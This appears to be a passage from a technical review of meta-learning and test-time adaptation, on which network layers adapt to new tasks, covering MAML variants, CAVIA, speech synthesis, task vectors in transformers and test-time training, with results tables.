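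On the image problems, adapting only the selected layer usually did as well as adapting everything with the learned variances. The gains in accuracy over unrestricted adaptation were small (for example, 47.7% against 46.1% on 1-shot miniImageNet), but they were larger on distorted Omniglot tasks with few training images.

Chen and colleagues ran a more demanding test on speech synthesis, using WaveNet, a network that generates a sound wave one sample at a time and has 123 layers in 30 blocks. Each task was to imitate a new speaker from a few minutes of recordings. The largest variances were in the middle of the network, between blocks 10 and 21. Chen and colleagues adapted only the 12 layers with the largest variances, which hold 16% of the network's weights.

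Those layers respond to stretches of sound of about 43 to 85 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues explain the choice by pointing out that the network's input already supplies the pitch and the sequence of speech sounds. The lower blocks can therefore handle the fine shape of the wave, and the upper blocks the slow rhythm of a sentence, in the same way for every speaker. The layers in between handle what is specific to a voice.

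Listeners rated how natural the speech sounded from 1 to 5. Reptile here adapts every layer, starting from meta-learned weights.

| What adapts to the new speaker | 4 minutes of speech | 8 minutes of speech |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker embedding only, without meta-learning | 1.51 | 1.57 |
| The whole network, without meta-learning | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| The whole network, with Reptile | 1.93 | 2.09 |
| Twelve middle layers, with shrinkage | 1.98 | 2.28 |
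| Network trained on 40 hours of speech | – | 2.59 |

With 8 minutes of speech, adapting the twelve middle layers beat adapting the whole network by more than the margin of error, and with 4 minutes the two were level. All the scores are low because the researchers used a quarter of WaveNet's usual width to save computation. None of the methods adapted a different set of twelve layers, so the results show that adapting a small set is enough but only suggest that the middle is the right place for it.

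### Adapting a few extra inputs

The inner loop can also leave every ordinary weight alone. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning*, added a short list of numbers, the context parameters φ, as extra inputs to one layer. Their method, CAVIA, starts φ at zero for each task and changes only φ in the inner loop:

φ ← 0 − α ∇_φ L(φ, θ; support)

The outer loop trains all the other weights θ, including those that connect φ to the network. φ starts at zero, and the connecting weights set how strongly each inner-loop step changes the network, as the upper weight did in the two-weight model of the last section. CAVIA therefore hardly depended on the inner-loop learning rate. When Zintgraf and colleagues varied this rate from 0.000001 to 10, the outer loop rescaled the connecting weights to compensate, whereas MAML worked only in a narrow range.

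On the sine curves, where tasks differ only in height and phase, the error was 0.84 with one context parameter and 0.21 with two. More parameters barely helped, so the number needed matches the number of ways in which the tasks differ. MAML, which adapts about 1,600 weights, had an error of 0.33, or 0.23 when it also received extra inputs. Zintgraf and colleagues fed the context parameters in at the first layer, which the shrinkage method also selected for sine curves, but they report no comparison with other positions on this problem.

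On miniImageNet, CAVIA adapts 100 context parameters, which scale and shift the feature maps after the third convolutional layer. With 32 filters per layer, it did worse than MAML on 5-shot tasks (59.1% against 63.2%). With 512 filters it reached 65.9%, whereas doubling MAML's filters from 32 to 64 lowered its accuracy to 61.9%. Because CAVIA adapts only 100 parameters, its network can grow without overfitting to the 25 training images in a 5-shot task. On a simulated cheetah that has to run at a set speed or in a set direction, CAVIA adapted 50 parameters, compared with more than 10,000 for MAML, and did better after one gradient step, though MAML caught up on the speed task after three.

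Zintgraf and colleagues also conclude that some benchmarks need very little adaptation. If two numbers are enough to describe a task, the network only has to identify the task, and good results are weak evidence of how well it would learn something new.

### Learning rates below zero

Meta-SGD allows negative learning rates, which make the inner loop move a weight in the direction that raises the support loss. Starshak (2022), in *Negative Inner-Loop Learning Rates Learn Universal Features*, trained Meta-SGD on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks. The average rate was negative in all four convolutional layers, from −0.004 in the second to −0.018 in the fourth, and positive only in the head, at 0.043. The spread within each layer was larger than the magnitude of its average, so many weights in the body still had positive rates.

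Starshak tested the features by cosine comparison and found that adapting to one task made them about 0.2 percentage points better on other tasks, while MAML's became 0.3 points worse. Starshak proposes that negative learning rates push features away from the current task and towards ones that suit every task. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and it comes from one network per method.

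The explanation is also doubtful because the outer loop rewards only accuracy on the task just adapted to, so training does not favor better features for other tasks. A more plausible reason is that the query photographs differ from the five support photographs, and moving the body slightly uphill on the support loss may offset the head's tendency to overfit those five.

### When the best place is near the output

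On few-shot image tests, methods that learn where to adapt agree fairly well. They leave the lower layers mostly alone and change the upper part of the body, often the last convolutional layer more than the head. In these tests, every input is a photograph or a drawn character, and only the classes change. When the input changes but the answers keep their meaning, as with rotated digits, the bottom layers adapt. Sine curves are a mixed case because phase alters the input and amplitude alters the output, but adapting the first layer still worked best. In speech, the middle layers adapt because the inputs already account for what happens in the layers on either side. These results fit the rule from surgical fine-tuning that the layer to change is the one where the tasks start to differ.

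The evidence for adapting the upper layers in the inner loop is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because most of them use the same four-layer network on small images. In that network, the upper layers are only one or two layers and hold a large share of the weights. Restoring MAML's original inner learning rate, number of inner steps and network width together moved it from far behind BOIL to roughly level with it on 5-shot tasks. The speech result is the only one here from a network with more than a hundred layers, and it did not favour the upper layers.

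Engineers still mostly choose the layers by hand, as Al-Sanaani and colleagues did when they adapted only the top of their 2026 heart-scan network. If new scans differ mainly because a hospital uses another scanner, adapting much lower layers could work better. Learned masks or variances could test this without anyone choosing the layer in advance, provided the training tasks include scans from several scanners.

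## Adaptation inside transformers while they run

The inner loops described so far all adapt by taking gradient steps. A large language model can also adapt to a task without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it answers "Yellow". Since the weights stay fixed, we can instead ask at which layers the activations begin to depend on the task that the examples demonstrate.

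### Reading as an inner loop

In-context learning has the two loops of meta-learning, with training on many sequences as the outer loop and reading one prompt as the inner loop. Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, made this explicit by training transformers from scratch on sequences of inputs and outputs, each generated by a different linear function. They tested the transformers on functions that had not appeared in training. The transformers predicted about as well as least squares, the optimal way to fit a linear function to such data. Transformers also learned to fit sparse linear functions, two-layer networks and decision trees from the prompt.

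Each training sequence comes from a different function, so memorising individual functions would not help. The outer loop can lower the loss only by improving how the network uses the earlier pairs in a sequence. Unlike in MAML, the adaptation exists only in the activations and disappears with the prompt.

### Features first, then a rule

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, studied tasks that share some structure. In each sequence, the outputs follow

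y = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + noise

where Φ is a fixed neural network of one to four layers, the same in every sequence, and w is a list of weights drawn afresh for each one. The best strategy is to compute Φ(x) for every input and then fit w by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

Suppose Φ(x) is the absolute value of x, and the prompt contains the pairs (−2, 6) and (1, 3). Fitting a line through the origin to the raw inputs gives a slope of −1.8 and predicts 7.2 for x = −4. Fitting it to the absolute values gives a slope of 3, which matches both pairs, and predicts 12. If the next prompt contains (−2, −2) and (1, −1), the slope becomes −1, but the absolute value is still the right feature.

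Guo and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out this strategy with

L + O(κ log(B_Φ B_w / ε)) layers

Here L is the depth of Φ, B_Φ and B_w bound the sizes of the features and the fitted weights, ε is the allowed error, and κ grows as the ridge penalty shrinks. In the construction, the first L + 2 layers compute the features and copy each one to the position of its label. The remaining layers simulate gradient descent on w. Each step shrinks the error by a constant factor, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

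The theorem establishes that such a transformer exists, not that training will find it. The paper therefore also trained 12-layer transformers and probed them, using linear regression to recover Φ(x) and the ideal prediction from each layer's activations. The transformers predicted nearly as well as the ideal ridge regression. Φ(x) became easier to recover through the lower layers and then harder through the upper ones, while the ideal prediction became steadily easier to recover from the first layer to the last. A deeper Φ took more layers to compute. In one transformer, with a four-layer Φ, the features appeared at layer 5, their copies appeared at layer 6, and the fitting began at layer 7. The boundary between computing the features and fitting was less sharp in other runs.

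Besides probing, the researchers tested the upper layers alone. They cut a trained transformer at layer 4, discarded the lower part, and fed the upper part linear problems without Φ through a small trainable input layer. When the input layer was a one-layer transformer, the upper part was nearly optimal. A one-layer transformer alone did no better than a trivial prediction, so the upper part must have done almost all of the fitting.

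This division resembles ANIL's fixed body and adapted head, and the tasks have the same form as those Collins and colleagues analysed. But ANIL changes the head's weights for each task, while the transformer's upper layers keep the same weights for every prompt and implement a procedure for finding w. That procedure also worked on problems without Φ, whereas the lower layers compute one particular Φ. Judged by reuse on another task, the upper layers are arguably more general than the lower ones.

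The experiment can't show that language models are organised this way. Its data are synthetic, and their structure nearly forces the network to compute Φ(x) first, since it can't fit a rule to Φ(x) before then.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for a similar boundary in seven openly available language models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. They gave a model several examples of a task, followed by a dummy query such as "Plum →", and saved the activations at the final arrow after some layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the activations at the arrow in the same layer with the saved ones. If the model answers "Yellow", the saved activations, called a task vector, must encode the task, because the second run has no other access to the examples.

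Averaged over 18 tasks, injecting a task vector kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, compared with 10% to 20% when the model saw only the query. Injection worked best at an intermediate layer, which was similar in LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers and so would be proportionally lower in the deeper ones. A task vector could also override the prompt. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense and the injected vector came from verbs changing to the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

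The averages include some weak cases. In the smallest model, a task vector gave 26% accuracy on translating English words into Spanish, compared with 76% when the model could see the examples. The largest model returned the first letter of a list 96% of the time without any examples, so that task is a weak test of task vectors. All the tasks had one-token answers, so the results may not extend to tasks that take several steps.

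Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the signal to particular attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples. The head's effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.25 is an effect of 0.15.

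The ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest effects were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the example answers. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. The researchers added this vector to the activations at the last token, about a third of the way through the network's layers. The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

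| Model | Layer that receives the vector | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

Todd and colleagues found that the vector had much less effect when they added it in the late layers. If it worked simply by making certain output words more likely, adding it late should work just as well. They conclude that it works by triggering computation in the layers above the one where it is added.

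Later work has mostly continued to look for function and task vectors in the middle layers. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) says that function vectors tend to emerge there and stay robust when the prompt varies. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) notes that a task vector's effect on the loss depends on the layer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a stricter standard, counting a task vector as formed only if using it works nearly as well as giving the model the examples and better than giving it none. How the vectors form is less settled. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that each is a linear combination of the demonstrations in the prompt.

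### When a model no longer needs the examples

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, located the boundary by blocking all attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. In some runs they also blocked attention to the instructions, but the sentence to translate stayed visible. If translation still works, the layers below have already passed on the task information the model needs.

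When attention was blocked from a low layer onward, the models produced almost no translation. Over a few middle layers, starting the block one layer higher raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by more than 20 points in some cases. Above those layers the score levelled off. In LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, it levelled off at around layer 14 for French into English and layer 18 for English into French, and instruction tuning barely changed this. In BLOOM 3B it levelled off at layers 15 to 20 of 30, but in GPT-Neo 2.7B only at about layer 25 of 32, well past the middle.

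A control experiment also blocked attention to the source sentence. The model needed that sentence up to much higher layers, so the levelling-off is specific to the task information. With five examples in the prompt, dropping them after layer 14 would save about 45% of the computation.

The LLaMA figures agree fairly well with the transition layers, 10 to 15, that Zhao, Ziser and Cohen found in Llama 2 7B. Sia and colleagues also tested which layers are most useful to train, by training LoRA in one layer at a time. Training earlier layers, including those where the model recognizes the task, gave better translation than training later ones. This fits the poor results from fine-tuning only the top layers of OLMo2 and Llama3-8B.

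In these language models, the examples have mostly had their effect before the upper half of the layers, whereas Guo and colleagues' transformers start fitting to the examples at roughly that point. The tasks probably explain the difference. A language model has already learned French and antonyms, so the examples only have to indicate which learned task to perform. The transformers in the synthetic task had to estimate a new list of numbers in every sequence, which required finished features. A language model might use its layers more like them when a prompt teaches it something new, but these experiments didn't test such a prompt.

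### Training on the text while reading it

In-context learning takes a lot of computation when the context is long, because attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a model attends only to the most recent 8,000 tokens and stores the earlier text in its weights. It does this through test-time training, which means training on the input while processing it.

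Let ℓ_t(W) be the loss on token t, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that a model with weights W gives to the token that actually comes next. The model reads the text in batches of b tokens (1,000 in the main experiments) and takes one gradient step after each:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η (1/b) Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

where the sum runs over the tokens of batch i and η is the learning rate. This is the inner loop. The outer loop trains the starting weights W₀ to minimise the loss over a whole text of T tokens:

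L(W₀) = (1/T) Σᵢ Σ_t ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

where the inner sum again covers the tokens of batch i. Each batch is scored with the weights left by the batches before it. In MAML's terms, it is first a query set for the current weights and then a support set for the next ones.

For a text of three batches, the model predicts the first with W₀, trains on it to get W₁, predicts the second with W₁, trains on that to get W₂, and predicts the third with W₂. If the average losses on the batches are 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4, the outer loss is their mean, 2.67. Ordinary pretraining would score all three batches with W₀, so its loss would not reflect how quickly the model learns when it starts from W₀.

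In a small transformer without attention layers, test-time training barely beat having no memory when it started from ordinary weights, but came close to full attention when it started from meta-learned weights.

With 3 billion weights, the method's advantage over full attention held steady as the context grew to 128,000 tokens, and it processed a context of that length 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Two other designs that use a constant amount of computation per token, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind as the context grew. The weights store the gist of a text rather than its details. When asked to find a number hidden in 128,000 tokens, the model succeeded 5% of the time, against 86% for full attention. Training on 8,000-token contexts was also 3.4 times slower than with full attention.

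Some of the gain comes before any adaptation. The model already beat full attention on the first 1,000 tokens, before it had taken a gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights only have to suit the current batch, because later updates will adapt them to later text, while a fixed model's weights have to suit all the text.

### Why only the last quarter of the blocks

In the inner loop, Tandon and colleagues update only the feed-forward parts of the last quarter of the blocks. They freeze the attention and normalisation layers and the embeddings because updating them made the outer loop unstable. Each block that adapts also has a second feed-forward part that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

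They chose the last quarter of the layers by experiment. In a model with 24 layers and 760 million weights, they updated the last 1, 3, 6 or 12 layers and compared the loss at context lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The model kept pace with full attention as the context grew only when they updated 6 or 12 layers, and updating 12 was no better than updating 6.

Tandon and colleagues justify updating only the last 6 of the 24 blocks by storage and computation, not by layer specialisation, although a model that does as well as it needs to while adapting near its output appears to support that hypothesis. The updated weights have to hold the context, so updating too few of them loses information. This explains how many blocks to update, but it would apply equally well to blocks near the input. They update the last blocks because doing so requires less backpropagation. Gradients start at the output,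 so updating the last 6 blocks means passing gradients back through 6 blocks, while updating the first 6 would mean passing them through all 24.

Every version in the experiment updated a run of blocks ending at the top layer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of blocks updated. Updating the middle 6 blocks might have worked better, as training middle layers did for maths in OLMo2, though predicting the next token of a book is a different goal from learning to solve problems.

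Another comparison suggests that the position of the updates is not very important, at least for short contexts. An earlier version updated small feed-forward parts in every block. At a context of 8,000 tokens, its loss was 2.806, against 2.805 for the final method, a difference that Tandon and colleagues treat as noise. The final method had other advantages: it took half as long per token and had five times as much storage (88 million weights instead of 18 million). They expected the extra storage to matter for longer texts.

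Where the adapting weights sit relative to attention seems to matter. An earlier method by Clark and colleagues added them only at the end of the model. In Tandon and colleagues' experiments, placing them between attention layers was critical for keeping the gain on larger models.

### Adapting the head or every layer

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, compared adapting the last layer with adapting the whole network, though on a much easier problem. For each test image of a handwritten digit, they fine-tuned a convolutional network on similar training images, then classified the test image. They did this with networks of eleven widths, fine-tuning either only the last layer or all layers. The error rates were nearly identical, even though they had chosen the settings for the whole-network version separately.

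They also give a reason why a new head can be enough. A network may represent more concepts than it has units by letting the concepts overlap. A single head for all images then has to compromise among them, while a head for a small neighbourhood needs to read only a few. In a constructed example with d₁ concepts and d₂ units, the best single head has an expected squared error of 1 − d₂/d₁ (0.75 with 1,000 concepts and 250 units), while a local head has none. The adapted heads in their experiments were very local. Ten of them, each fitted to one digit's neighbourhood, averaged only 36% accuracy on the whole test set, compared with 98.6% for the original head.

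The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the lower layers had no shift to correct. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, blurred or noisy images needed changes to the first block. The digit result therefore supports adapting only the head when the features already suit the input. For language models, Hübotter and colleagues trained LoRA additions instead and didn't compare layers.

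*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA in both loops, with additions to every weight matrix in every layer. The model receives several attempts by other models at a problem. The inner loop trains the LoRA additions to predict the text of those attempts, and the model then writes its own solution. The outer loop trains the additions' starting values so that this solution is correct.

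The table gives accuracy (%) for a model with 1.7 billion weights when all eight attempts had reached a wrong answer.

| Problems | Ordinary LoRA start, after the inner loop | Meta-learned start, before the inner loop | Meta-learned start, after the inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 5.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Apex 2025 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| ArXivMath | 10.8 | 2.8 | 23.6 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 18.2 |

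Neither the inner loop nor the meta-learned start helped much without the other. Some of these sets are small (Apex has 12 problems, so 16.7% is two of them), but the pattern is the same in all four. The results show that learning where LoRA starts can help a large model adapt, which the experiments on small convolutional networks had not settled. Because the outer loop trained the matrices A and B together, it is unclear whether the gain comes from A steering the updates, as the upper weight does in the two-weight model.

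Across ten benchmarks, the method scored 23.6% on such problems, compared with 13.0% for the next best way of combining the attempts. The same model scored about 5 points higher when it reasoned at length without using the attempts.

Wu and colleagues didn't try leaving out any layers, and they had less reason to. Their inner loop reads about 6,000 tokens once, which took 1.9 of the 25.2 seconds the model needed per problem, so backpropagating through the whole network adds little time. A model that trains on every batch of a 128,000-token text has to backpropagate many times. The two methods' choices of layers reflect their limits on computation at least as much as any difference between upper and lower layers.
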